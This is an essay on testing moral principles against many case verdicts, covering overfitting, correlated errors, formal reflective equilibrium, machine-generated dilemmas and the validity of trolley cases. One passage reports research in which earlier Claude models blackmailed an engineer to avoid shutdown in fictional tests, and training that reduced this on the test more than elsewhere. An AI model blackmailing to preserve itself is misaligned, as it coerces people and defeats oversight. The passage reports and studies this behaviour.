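A bad principle can fit a few cases by accident. Suppose someone proposes that killing one person to save five is permissible if and only if it is done by throwing a switch. This principle fits the usual verdicts on Switch, Footbridge and Transplant, but it would also let the surgeon take the young man's organs with a machine started by a switch. Premise 3, that a principle has better support if it fits more cases, is most plausible as a safeguard against such accidental fits. But some of the extra verdicts will be wrong, so premise 3 can't be judged separately from premise 5, that the verdicts are accurate enough.

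### Principles that fit by luck

Daniels called a principle that fits our moral judgments only by luck an accidental generalization. He hoped to expose such principles with background theories, such as a theory of what a person is or what morality is for. To do this, the theories must rest on judgments other than the ones the principle fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and who defends this with the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices. If they hold the theory only because of that conviction, it adds no support.

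Margaret Holmgren suggested that it may be better to combine Daniels's remedy with DePaul's, which was simply to look at enough cases. This makes sense because the organ machine shows that the switch principle fails, while a theory of why killing is wrong could explain why switches don't matter, and so count against similar principles that nobody has refuted yet.

DePaul's remedy works quickly on principles that fail often. A principle that gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases has an 86% chance of passing a test of three random cases, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. Rarer failures take more cases to find. A principle that fails in one case out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 100 cases, but practically no chance of passing 100,000.

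The same arithmetic applies when a principle passes every case tested. If a principle fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases include no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a principle passes *n* random cases, we can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 3/*n* of all the cases they were drawn from, in the sense that a higher failure rate would have produced a counterexample at least 95% of the time. The limit is about 3% for 100 cases and 0.003% for 100,000. For three cases, where the approximation is poor, the exact limit is 63%, so passing Switch, Footbridge and Transplant rules out very little.

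The rule assumes that the verdicts are correct and that the cases are independent and representative, unlike 100,000 variants of Switch. The cases must also be new. If someone has already revised the principle to fit them, it is certain to pass, so a programmer should set some cases aside and use them only for the final test. The rule also counts every failure equally, but a principle that goes wrong three times in 100,000 could still be a terrible guide if those three cases are decisions about going to war.

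### When one counterexample is enough

Even a true principle is very unlikely to have a perfect record on 100,000 cases, because some of the verdicts will be wrong. Suppose that 2% of them are, that the errors are independent, and that the tester rejects any principle that meets a counterexample. The chance that a true principle survives *n* cases is then 0.98ⁿ:

| Number of cases | Chance that a true principle survives |
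|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 500 | 0.004% |

If about 2% of judgments about cases are wrong, we should expect about 2,000 false counterexamples when a true principle is tested on 100,000 cases. A machine that rejected a principle after one counterexample would therefore reject every principle it tested, true or false. A philosopher who used the same rule with only three cases would do better at keeping true principles.

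Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg call a method error-fragile if a single mistake can make its results badly wrong. Timothy Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, argues that the method many philosophers use is uncomfortably close to error-fragile. One safeguard is that a counterexample rarely gains acceptance unless most of the philosophers concerned find it convincing. This removes one person's eccentric mistakes, but not mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

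Williamson thinks many such mistakes come from heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give the right answer. *Heuristics* (2023) describes one that he sums up as "Small changes don't matter". If we read that Mary was in London and took a step, we assume that she is still in London, although one step could have taken her across the city's boundary. He doesn't apply this heuristic to trolley cases, but it may have influenced Thomson's view that the extra track in the loop case makes no major moral difference. She may be right, but a long enough series of small changes would also turn Switch into Footbridge.

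Williamson's *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* mentions another heuristic that matters for ethics. People combine reasons as if adding weights to a scale, and this sometimes gives the wrong result because reasons can interact.

We can count a principle's conflicts with verdicts about particular cases and compare it with its rivals, as Rawls recommended, instead of rejecting it at the first counterexample. Suppose a true principle competes with one that fails in 5% of cases, and 2% of the verdicts are wrong. In 100,000 cases, the true principle will conflict with about 2,000 verdicts and its rival with about 6,800. Even 100 cases would usually be enough to tell them apart.

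Testing more cases helps most when two principles seldom disagree. If the rival differs from the true principle in only one case in 1,000, a set of 100 cases will probably include no such case. A set of 100,000 will include about 100, and if errors are independent, about 98 of the verdicts on those cases will favour the true principle. No philosopher has time to look for differences this rare by judging random cases, so machines would have an advantage here.

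### Fitting the mistakes

Another way to deal with a counterexample is to amend the principle, but this can lead to overfitting, which means making the principle so complicated that it fits the mistaken verdicts as well as the correct ones. Williamson takes the idea from the sciences, where researchers fit curves to measurements. They can always fit *n* measurements at different points exactly by choosing a suitable equation with *n* adjustable numbers.

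Suppose *y* is really equal to *x*, and someone measures *y* when *x* is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The results are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4, with a mistake in the fourth. The line *y* = *x* misses one point. A more complicated equation, with powers of *x* up to the fourth, goes through all five. But when *x* is 6, the line correctly predicts 6 and the complicated equation predicts −34. The line also makes the bad measurement easy to spot, while the complicated equation fits it as closely as the others.

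Williamson sees the same pattern in philosophers' attempts to define knowledge. They began with justified true belief, met counterexamples, and added one condition after another without settling on a definition. Ethics has similar sequences of amendments. Thomson's amendment about stringent rights may have been an improvement, or it may have been the first of many clauses added to the principle.

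If a programmer told a machine to remove every conflict, it could add an exception to the principle for each of the 2,000 wrong verdicts. The principle would then fit all 100,000 cases, but the original was true, so the exceptions would make it worse. They would also give wrong answers about new cases that resembled the misjudged ones.

Williamson's remedy is to prefer simple theories, accept that they fit the verdicts less closely, and treat an isolated conflict as an anomaly that someone may explain later. This would make it easy to dismiss any inconvenient verdict as the product of a heuristic, so he sets four conditions for a convincing dismissal, using the definition of knowledge as his example. One must identify the heuristic, give independent evidence that people use it, show that it produces the verdict, and explain why the verdict is false given what people mean by "knowledge".

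Singer's attack on the Footbridge verdict meets some of these conditions. He names a cause, an evolved aversion to killing at close quarters, and brain-imaging studies provide some evidence that such cases provoke more emotion. To meet the last condition, which is the hardest, Singer would have to explain why "wrong" does not apply to the push when nearly everyone who understands the word says it does. His doubts that the way one kills matters morally are only part of an explanation.

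### Simplicity in ethics

Williamson's case for simplicity comes from science and may not carry over to ethics. Scientists prefer simple equations largely because these predict new measurements better. A simple moral principle can only predict further verdicts, and if the old verdicts were biased, the new ones probably will be too.

The bioethicist John Arras raised a related objection, which Freivogel (2023) discusses in *Virtuously Circular*. Arras argued that if coherence in ethics means only consistency, it rules out too few theories. If it means the richer coherence found in science, it relies on a doubtful comparison between moral judgments and observations, which have a firmer standing. Freivogel answers that coherence can also require a theory to be simple and broad in scope, without treating moral judgments as observations. That makes coherence more demanding, but Freivogel does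 not dispute the separate charge that simplicity and breadth may not lead to the truth.

Morality might also be complicated. Annette Baier and Bernard Williams doubted that a systematic theory could capture it, and if they were right, a preference for simple principles would lead us away from the correct view. Ted Sider has argued more generally that simplicity is a virtue only in theories about the most fundamental level of reality. Williamson replies that geologists, biologists and even detectives prefer simple explanations. This is a good reply to Sider, but a detective can confirm a simple explanation with a fingerprint or a confession, and we have nothing comparable to confirm a moral principle.

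People also disagree about which conflicts are stray. A reader commenting on Leiter Reports (2025) argues that when people's use of language departs robustly and systematically from a simple theory, the theory itself should explain the departure, without extra heuristics. The commenter is less sure about metaphysics, where the people who supply the intuitions often have a stake in the theory. By this standard, the public's verdict on Footbridge looks like something a moral theory should explain. Williamson tends instead to keep the simple theory and accept its counterintuitive results. Greco (2025), in a review of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, calls him "a paradigmatic bullet biter" and cites his view that a single hair marks the boundary between being bald and not.

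A large set of cases can show whether a principle's conflicts with people's judgments form a pattern. If 2,000 conflicts have nothing in common, they are probably mistakes. If 1,500 of them involve using someone's body without consent, then either the principle needs an exception or people share a bias about bodies. The pattern can't show which is true, so Daniels's background theories are useful here too.

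The forum post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues that many AI systems could work on philosophy in parallel, as they could in the sciences, if Williamson is right that philosophy advances by small contributions and uses methods much like those of other sciences. The post expresses doubt that he is right. The difficulty over simplicity is one reason to doubt his view, at least in ethics.

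### When the mistakes have a common cause

The calculations so far assumed that mistakes about different cases are independent, which is rarely true when the verdicts come from a single source. A language model with an omission bias, for instance, will favour inaction in case after case. Mistakes that share a cause in this way are called correlated errors, and they don't average out over many cases.

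Statisticians measure the damage with an effective sample size, the number of independent verdicts that would give an equally precise average. Let *v* be the variance of the error in one verdict (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and let *r* be the correlation between the errors in any two. The average error of *n* verdicts then has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent verdicts it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

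*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Even a small correlation limits how much information additional verdicts can add. If *r* is 0.05, 100 verdicts carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and 100,000 carry about as much as 20, which is the most that any number of verdicts can provide. When 2% of verdicts are wrong, a correlation of 0.05 means that finding one mistake raises the chance of a mistake in any other given case from 2% to about 7%.

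This makes it hard to tell whether a principle's conflicts are due to bad verdicts. With independent errors, a true principle tested on 100,000 cases would almost always have a conflict rate within about 0.1 percentage points of 2%. With a correlation of 0.05, the rate would typically differ from 2% by about three points, so a rate of 5% would be no reason to reject the principle. Correlation could also reduce machines' advantage in separating similar principles. If the 100 cases on which two principles disagree are all alike, one shared mistake could make most of those verdicts favour the wrong principle.

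The formula assumes that every pair of errors is equally correlated, so it underestimates the effective number of cases if different kinds of case lead to different mistakes. For example, if the 100,000 cases fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and errors are correlated at 0.05 within a group but not between groups, the effective number is almost 17,000. Verdicts from several models also help to the extent that the models make different mistakes. A programmer who can collect another 10,000 verdicts should therefore add new kinds of case or new judges before writing more variants of Switch.

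### Scoring the trade-off

Anyone who automates case-testing has to decide how much a conflict should count against a principle, how much simplicity should count for it, and how reluctant to be about withdrawing a verdict. The formal model by Beisbart and colleagues makes these decisions explicit. It represents a person's position as a set of commitments, *C*, which are the sentences the person accepts (including verdicts on cases), and a theory, *T*, which consists of principles and whatever they imply. Given the initial commitments, *C*₀, the position's score is

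*Z*(*C*, *T* | *C*₀) = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness.

The three weights, written α, add up to 1. Each of the other terms has a maximum of 1 and loses the square of a proportion:

- **Account** measures how well the theory fits the commitments. It is 1 − (*d*/*N*)², where *N* is the number of sentences under discussion, not counting their negations. The misfit, *d*, goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication that the person hasn't accepted.
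- **Systematicity** rewards a theory that implies a lot from few principles. It is 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*c*)², where *k* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
- **Faithfulness** measures how far the person has kept the initial commitments. It is 1 − (*l*/*N*)², where *l* is the number of those commitments that the person has dropped or reversed.

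The researchers' main example has seven sentences. The first, s1, works as a general principle that implies s3, s4 and s5 and rules out s6. A rival principle, s2, implies s5, s6 and s7 and rules out s4. Suppose someone accepts s3, s4 and s5 and rejects s6. Then s1 explains everything they believe. Now they consider one more case and accept s7, on which s1 is silent. They can add s7 to the theory as a second principle that covers only that case, withdraw it, or keep it as an unexplained verdict. Each response lowers one of the three terms from 1 to 1 − 1/49, or about 0.98, and leaves the others at 1. The scores therefore depend entirely on the weights:

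| Response to the new verdict | What it lowers | Score with the researchers' weights | Score with two weights exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a principle for this case | Systematicity | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| Leave the verdict unexplained | Account | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Withdraw the verdict | Faithfulness | 0.998 | 0.989 |

The researchers' weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. With these weights, the best response is to withdraw the verdict, so the added case does not change the principle. In the last column, the case and the verdict are the same, but the weights for systematicity and faithfulness are swapped. The best response is then to complicate the theory, which is how overfitting starts.

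New verdicts have more effect if the same rival principle explains them. Suppose the person at first accepts only s3, s4 and s5, and then also accepts s6 and s7. With the researchers' weights, s1 and s2 now do equally well and the simulation chooses between them at random, so a handful of new verdicts can overturn a principle.

Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random sets of initial commitments, and in 95% of runs it reached a position with the highest possible score. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figure was 88%. Of these top-scoring positions, 75% in the first set of runs and 65% in the second were also full equilibria, meaning that the theory implied all of the commitments and nothing else. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* reports a larger set of simulations with four versions of the model. The results depended so heavily on the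 weights and other settings that the report contains no general conclusion about which version works best.

The model is far from being able to handle 100,000 verdicts, because at each step it compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments. Freivogel counts 1,163 consistent theories and 2,186 sets of commitments for the seven-sentence example, and the number of sets roughly triples with each further sentence. A practical program would have to make small changes instead, with no guarantee that they would lead to a good result. The model also treats all commitments as equally firm, so it penalizes withdrawing the belief that slavery is wrong no more than withdrawing a hesitant verdict about a trolley problem with a loop of track. The researchers say that they could easily add degrees of confidence, but someone would then have to supply a number for each verdict.

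In the formula for account, the penalty depends on the proportion of verdicts that conflict with the principle. A principle that conflicts with 2% of them loses 0.0004 whether there are 100 cases or 100,000. Adding cases that resemble the old ones will therefore leave the score about the same. The score will change only if the principle does better or worse on the new cases than on the old ones.

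## What machine-generated dilemmas cover and leave out

The fourth premise is that the test cases represent the cases that matter. A case set's coverage is the extent to which it includes the kinds of situations where we want to apply the principle. Even 100,000 variants of Switch would give poor coverage for a principle also meant to apply to vaccination policy and overcrowded hospitals.

Writing 100,000 varied cases by hand is impractical. A programmer can produce them in bulk by filling in a template with every combination of some listed features, but the cases will vary only in those features. In free generation, a language model writes new cases instead. It can go beyond a fixed list, but it tends to repeat itself, often in ways that are hard to notice in any single case.

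### Filling in a template

The best-known template is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which members of the public decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. They made 40 million decisions, according to *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026). In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) used a program to generate 50,000 such scenarios for language models. In one, the car either drives on and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal, or swerves into a concrete barrier and kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The program varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their species, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were obeying the signal. Like people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller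 ones. PaLM 2, a Google model, leaned slightly towards saving fewer people.

Suppose a template has 20 features, each of which is either present or absent. That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer can write out in moments. But if we only want to see every pairing of values, such as a child who is crossing legally and a child who is not, eight cases are enough:

1. In the first case, no feature is present.
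2. Each feature is present in exactly four of the other seven cases, and no two features have the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four cases from seven, so 20 features are no problem.
3. Any two groups of four chosen from seven must overlap, so some case has both features.
4. The two groups are not identical, so some case has the first feature without the second, and another has the second without the first. The first case has neither.

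The remaining 1,048,568 combinations contain no new pairings. If moral features interacted only two at a time, a philosopher could match the machine's coverage in an afternoon.

They may well interact in larger groups. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, for example, but the pleasure a crowd takes in a public execution arguably makes the execution worse. This is a stronger version of Williamson's warning that reasons don't always add up like weights on a scale. If Dancy is right, a third feature can also change how two others interact. Take the question of whether you may hit a man, and consider three facts about the fight:

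| Is he attacking you? | Did you attack him first? | Have you tried to stop the fight? | May you hit him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two of the three questions, these four cases include every possible pair of answers. They all fit the principle that you may hit someone only if he is attacking you and you didn't attack him first. Suppose you started the fight, then backed away with your hands up, and he is still coming at you. Most people would say you may now defend yourself, but the principle forbids it. That case has "yes" in all three columns, and a set can cover every pair without including it.

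Covering larger groups of features takes more cases, though nothing like a million. If a programmer tossed a coin for each of the 20 features, 100 random cases would include every three-way combination more than 98% of the time. The full million is only necessary if all 20 features might interact at once. Dancy's view sets no limit on how many can, so the machine's advantage is greatest for people who agree with him. (They are also the people least likely to think that a principle will survive the test.)

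Both the eight cases and the million leave out any feature that nobody listed, such as the people whom MedEthEx's tuberculosis patient might infect. Takemoto's nine dimensions also leave out why the brakes failed, but if a passenger had ignored a warning light for a month, many people would think that he should bear the risk instead of the pedestrians. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) criticizes tests of models in general because they can only cover the features that their designers anticipated. Researchers have tried asking models to suggest the features, which works in controlled settings, but Kierans and colleagues say that it does not carry over to novel situations.

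### Asking a model for new cases

A model that writes whole cases could in principle include the warning light even if no one had thought of it. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) gives the prompt its researchers used to ask GPT-4o for "a diverse set of morally charged real-life scenarios." The prompt included several examples, and asking a model for diversity doesn't guarantee that its scenarios will be diverse.

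Language models often reuse the same details when they write stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one word from a set of 11. About half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a large sample of recent novels. One of the four models has public training data, and only 3.8% of the stories used in the later stages of its training contained any of the 11 words. So looking at what is common in a model's training data isn't enough to predict which situations it will overproduce.

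A prompt for moral dilemmas is more specific than "Write a story", so the problem is probably smaller for dilemmas than those figures suggest. But Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, used specific prompts from a Reddit writing forum and still found that the stories of ten models resembled one another more than people's stories did. Telling the models what to avoid did little to make the stories more varied, and neither did raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. The leading models' stories were individually close to human ones and lacked variety only as a collection. If the same is true of dilemmas, someone could read 50 of them, find each one realistic, and still know little about the range of cases they cover.

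*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) casts doubt on using several models as a remedy. The researchers collected 50 answers to the same open-ended request from each of 25 models, then picked out the 50 most similar answers. If every model had its own style, these would all come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this work overstates the problem. It measured how alike the answers were against answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to the same question will look alike by that standard. Some of the effect remained under a fairer comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that better prompting reliably made answers more varied. That is hard to reconcile with Thennal D K and Hatzel's result unless the kind of prompting matters a good deal.

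There is less evidence about dilemmas, but it is more encouraging. In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100 scenarios for each of 12 values from China's official list, such as patriotism and the rule of law. The average distance in meaning between scenarios was 0.71 when the prompt contained only the name of the value, and 0.78 when it also contained a specific rule of conduct. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that dilemmas a model invented were about as varied as dilemmas a model extracted from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. However, this comparison used samples of 25, which are too small to reveal repetition that sets in after the first few hundred dilemmas, and four such novels are not a demanding standard for variety.

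De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also used a logic program to check whether the two duties in each dilemma really conflicted. Of the 185 dilemmas from the novels, 29 failed. Of the first 130 invented dilemmas, 29 also failed, mostly because a person could fulfil both duties. Such a case may be realistic, but it doesn't show which duty is more important.

Since specific prompts help, some researchers combine free generation with a list. *D2VBench* (2026) spreads its dilemmas evenly over 158 values and removes near-duplicates. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a program that combines entries from four lists (a moral tension, a relationship, a setting and a complication) and has a model write a dilemma for each combination. This avoids the lighthouse problem, and the model may add details that aren't on the lists. But those details again reflect the model's tendencies, and the lists determine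 the main subject of every case.

The second of these projects then keeps only the dilemmas on which three model judges disagree strongly. This suits its purpose of collecting controversial cases, but it would be a bad filter for testing principles, because easy cases are often the ones that expose a terrible principle. If a principle permitted torturing people for fun, the best counterexample would be a case of torturing someone for fun, and the filter would discard it because all three judges would agree. It would also discard every case on which the judges make the same mistake.

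Some gaps are easy to correct once someone has noticed them. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that scenarios written by GPT-4o tended to involve care and fairness more than sanctity, the moral concern with purity and the sacred. The researchers selected scenarios to even this out and ended up with 1,068 about care and 803 about sanctity. They could do this because GPT-4o had also labelled the scenarios by which of six moral concerns they involved. This method can't correct gaps in categories that nobody has thought to count.

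### How common trolley-style sets are

Most studies test models on cases more complex than trolley problems. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 53 (77%) used more complex cases and 17 (25%) used simple ones such as trolley problems, with some using both. Artificial dilemmas of all kinds appeared in 54% of the papers, invented everyday scenarios in 35%, and real cases in 20%. The survey's search ended in July 2025, and several newer sets avoid trolley problems. *MoReBench*, for instance, covers 16 topics and draws on workplace problems, student debating cases and news about applied ethics.

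Counting cases gives a different picture, because templates make it easy to generate trolley cases in large numbers. The sets in the survey ranged from eight medical vignettes to over 97,000 trolley variants. The largest came from *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), which varied six features of the people at risk and translated the results into more than 100 languages, so it contains only about 1,000 different situations. The translations are useful for checking whether a model's verdicts depend on the language of the question, but they don't further test a principle about harming one to save several, which implies the same thing in every language.

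The mix of cases depends on which datasets a programmer combines. If the programmer pools those 97,000 variants with Takemoto's 50,000 scenarios, EthicsSuite's 20,000 and *MoReBench*'s 1,000, about 88% of the cases will be trolley-style. Wu and colleagues can also generate 404,505 dilemmas by pairing conflicting rules, and adding these would lower that share to about 26%.

Smaller trolley sets are more carefully designed, and they differ in what they cover. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 vignettes in the Moral Machine format, varying the sex, age, status and fitness of two groups of one to five people. They classified the reasons models gave for saving one group as concerning either outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, or duties, such as treating people equally. Every model gave more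 reasons about outcomes when the groups were unequal in size, and more about duties when they were equal. A researcher who included more unequal groups would therefore conclude that the same models gave more weight to outcomes. The mix of cases will probably matter even more across different kinds of situation than it does within this single template.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests 14 models on 27 "absurd" trolley problems, which are more imaginative. In one, diverting the trolley saves five people but destroys the *Mona Lisa*. Others involve a bribe, five sentient robots, or a trolley whose emissions harm the climate. The problems come from a public website where people have cast more than 100 million votes, so the models' verdicts can be compared with people's. In these votes, 73% of people chose to pull the lever in the original problem, 57% if it would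 cost them their life savings, and 38% if they would die. The number of votes falls from 15.3 million on the first problem to 6.9 million on the last, so the later verdicts come only from people who kept answering.

This small set covers self-sacrifice, property and pollution, which the Moral Machine format leaves out no matter how many scenarios a program generates from it. The set is still narrow in other ways, since nearly all the problems offer two options with exactly specified outcomes, and the models had to answer yes or no. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) used only five dilemmas, but one was about stealing a drug to save one's wife and another was about how to divide $100 with a stranger who can reject the offer. Anyone testing a general principle might learn more from those five dilemmas than from another 10,000 scenarios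 about self-driving cars.

### The effect of a lopsided set

Poor coverage can inflate a principle's score. Suppose a principle gives the right answer in 99% of trolley cases and 60% of all others. If 90% of the test cases are trolley cases, it scores 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 95%. But if only 1% of the cases to which we want to apply it resemble trolley cases, its score on the cases we care about is 0.01 × 99% + 0.99 × 60%, or about 60%. (The 1% is invented, but few people ever have to choose which of two groups will die.)

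A larger set of the same kind doesn't help. With 100,000 random cases from the lopsided mix, the margin of error on the 95% is only about 0.13 percentage points. The test gives a very precise answer to the wrong question, and it can also favour the wrong principle. Compare a rival that does somewhat worse on trolleys and much better elsewhere:

| | Trolley cases | Other cases | Score if 90% are trolley cases | Score if 1% are trolley cases |
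|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principle | 99% | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Rival | 90% | 80% | 89% | 80% |

The first principle scores six points higher than its rival on the lopsided set, but 20 points lower in the situations where we want to apply a principle. Adding cases in the same proportions would only make the programmer more confident in the worse principle.

In this example, the programmer already has the evidence to avoid the mistake. The 10,000 cases without trolleys are more than enough to show that the first principle fails on 40% of such cases. The programmer only has to report the two scores separately, or reweight them to match the cases that matter. But reweighting requires knowing how common each kind of case is, and "other cases" covers everything from tax evasion to breaking a promise to a child. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of case that is missing from the set, because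 it has no score.

It may be wrong to weight cases by how often they occur. A decision about a vaccine for a whole country is rare but matters more than thousands of broken promises. Weighting cases by their stakes would give sacrificial dilemmas more than 1%, though the extra weight should go to realistic ones about vaccines and hospital beds. Trolley cases could replace these only if verdicts about trolleys also hold for them.

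### Improving on the test without improving elsewhere

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into a practical version of this problem. Some earlier Claude models behaved badly when tested on fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to fix this by further training. The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation, but the rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that explained the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

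Separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of misbehaviour, showed no such improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In a different set of cases, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the cases look much less like the test. Training on them matched the best result on the test with about 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model also did best overall on an older version of the audit. The answers mattered at least as much as the choice of cases. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

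Training a model differs from revising a principle, since a written principle doesn't pick up habits from examples. The result also complicates premise 4, because the training cases that worked best were not a representative sample of the situations in the test. They seem to have worked because the answers gave reasons that applied to other situations, much as Thomson hoped a few well-chosen trolley cases would reveal a reason that applied beyond trolleys.

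The comparison is closer for checking the result. Setting some cases aside for a final test guards against overfitting to particular verdicts. But if one template or one model produced all the cases, the ones set aside have the same gaps as the rest. Kutasov and colleagues noticed the problem only because their audits used situations unlike those in the training data. The cases for the final test should therefore come from a different source.

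## Whether trolley dilemmas predict moral judgment elsewhere

Trolley-style cases are so quick to produce from templates that they could easily make up most of a large case set. This would do little harm if verdicts about trolleys also held in other situations. Psychologists use the term "external validity" for how far a finding from an experiment or an imagined case holds outside it.

Suppose Anna says that the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley. Her answer might predict her conduct, such as whether she would redirect a real danger from five people to one. It might predict her verdicts on other moral questions, such as whether a government may approve a vaccine that will save thousands of people and kill a few. Or it might predict her general outlook, such as whether she thinks a stranger's welfare matters as much as her brother's. It could predict one of these and not the others.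 Even if Anna froze beside a real switch, she might still be right that turning the trolley is permissible.

Anyone testing a moral principle mainly needs to know whether people's verdicts on trolley dilemmas predict their verdicts on other moral questions. Most of the research relates trolley verdicts to conduct and outlook, so it is less directly relevant to testing principles on cases than it seems.

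### Why trolley cases may be unusual

In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) argue that psychologists have relied too heavily on sacrificial dilemmas. They worry that the dilemmas amuse people, describe situations hardly anyone expects to face, and don't engage the thinking people use in ordinary moral life.

They collected some evidence for each complaint. Among 84 students who each read one of the two main trolley cases, 33% of those given Switch and 63% of those given Footbridge found it at least a little funny. People who find a case funny are probably not taking it entirely seriously. Another 223 people rated the realism of several scenarios on a seven-point scale. Footbridge averaged 3.5 and Switch 3.9, compared with 4.8 for an older dilemma about stealing a drug to save one's wife, and about 6.5 for questions about abortion and gay marriage.

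Disbelief can also change which case a person is judging. Students often doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley. In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues excluded participants who said they couldn't take the description seriously (about 5% in one study and 12% in another), but doubts about whether the act would work still affected the remaining participants' answers. A participant who expects the push to fail is judging an act that kills one person and saves nobody. If she calls it wrong, her verdict looks like a counterexample to a principle that permits harming one person to save five, but that principle doesn't permit the act she is judging.

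The evidence about ordinary moral thinking is less direct. On most moral issues, people with strong convictions feel uncomfortable around those who disagree. Among 48 people who judged both trolley cases, Bauman and colleagues found this pattern only in the minority who thought the cases fairly realistic. The others seem to have treated disagreement about Footbridge more like disagreement about a puzzle.

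All this makes trolley cases look odd, but it doesn't show that people would judge the same trade-off differently in a believable setting. Bauman and colleagues want researchers to test this with decisions about product safety, layoffs or scarce medical resources. They criticize psychologists' theories of how people make moral judgments, but not the structure of the dilemmas or philosophers' use of them.

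### Mice, electric shocks and money

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared students' answers to hypothetical dilemmas with what they did when the victims seemed real. First, 192 students rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one for several in ten such dilemmas. A week or two later, each student entered a laboratory alone and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students rated the same dilemmas and then only imagined the mouse experiment.

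Among the students who imagined the experiment, 34% said they would let the five mice be shocked, but only 16% of those in the laboratory did so. The earlier ratings predicted the imagined choice, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship. For the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. But students in the laboratory who had approved more of sacrifice reported less doubt and discomfort, and if they pressed the button, they did so sooner.

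Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour, and four groups of researchers published replies. Evans and Brandt pointed out that finding a relationship in one group and not in another doesn't show that the two groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said that the study had too few participants for such a test.

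Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, found a somewhat stronger link in the same data. The students had rated both how appropriate it was to sacrifice the one and how appropriate it was *not* to. Plunkett and Greene subtracted the second rating from the first and used the difference to predict the real choice. The odds ratio rose to 1.56, which is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Bostyn and Roets object that the subtraction treats the two ratings as equally informative, which nobody had checked. The sample of 192 students is too small to settle the dispute over whether the link was weak or absent.

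There is also some doubt about how real the choice felt to the students, who on average put the chance that no shock would come at 55%. Most were still very uncomfortable, and leaving out the 12 who were certain that the mice were safe did not change the results. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) also point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the researchers never asked whether redirecting the shock to the single mouse was appropriate. Students could have acted against their own moral judgment, whether or not they pressed the button. The experiment therefore compares judgments about one set of cases with behaviour in another.

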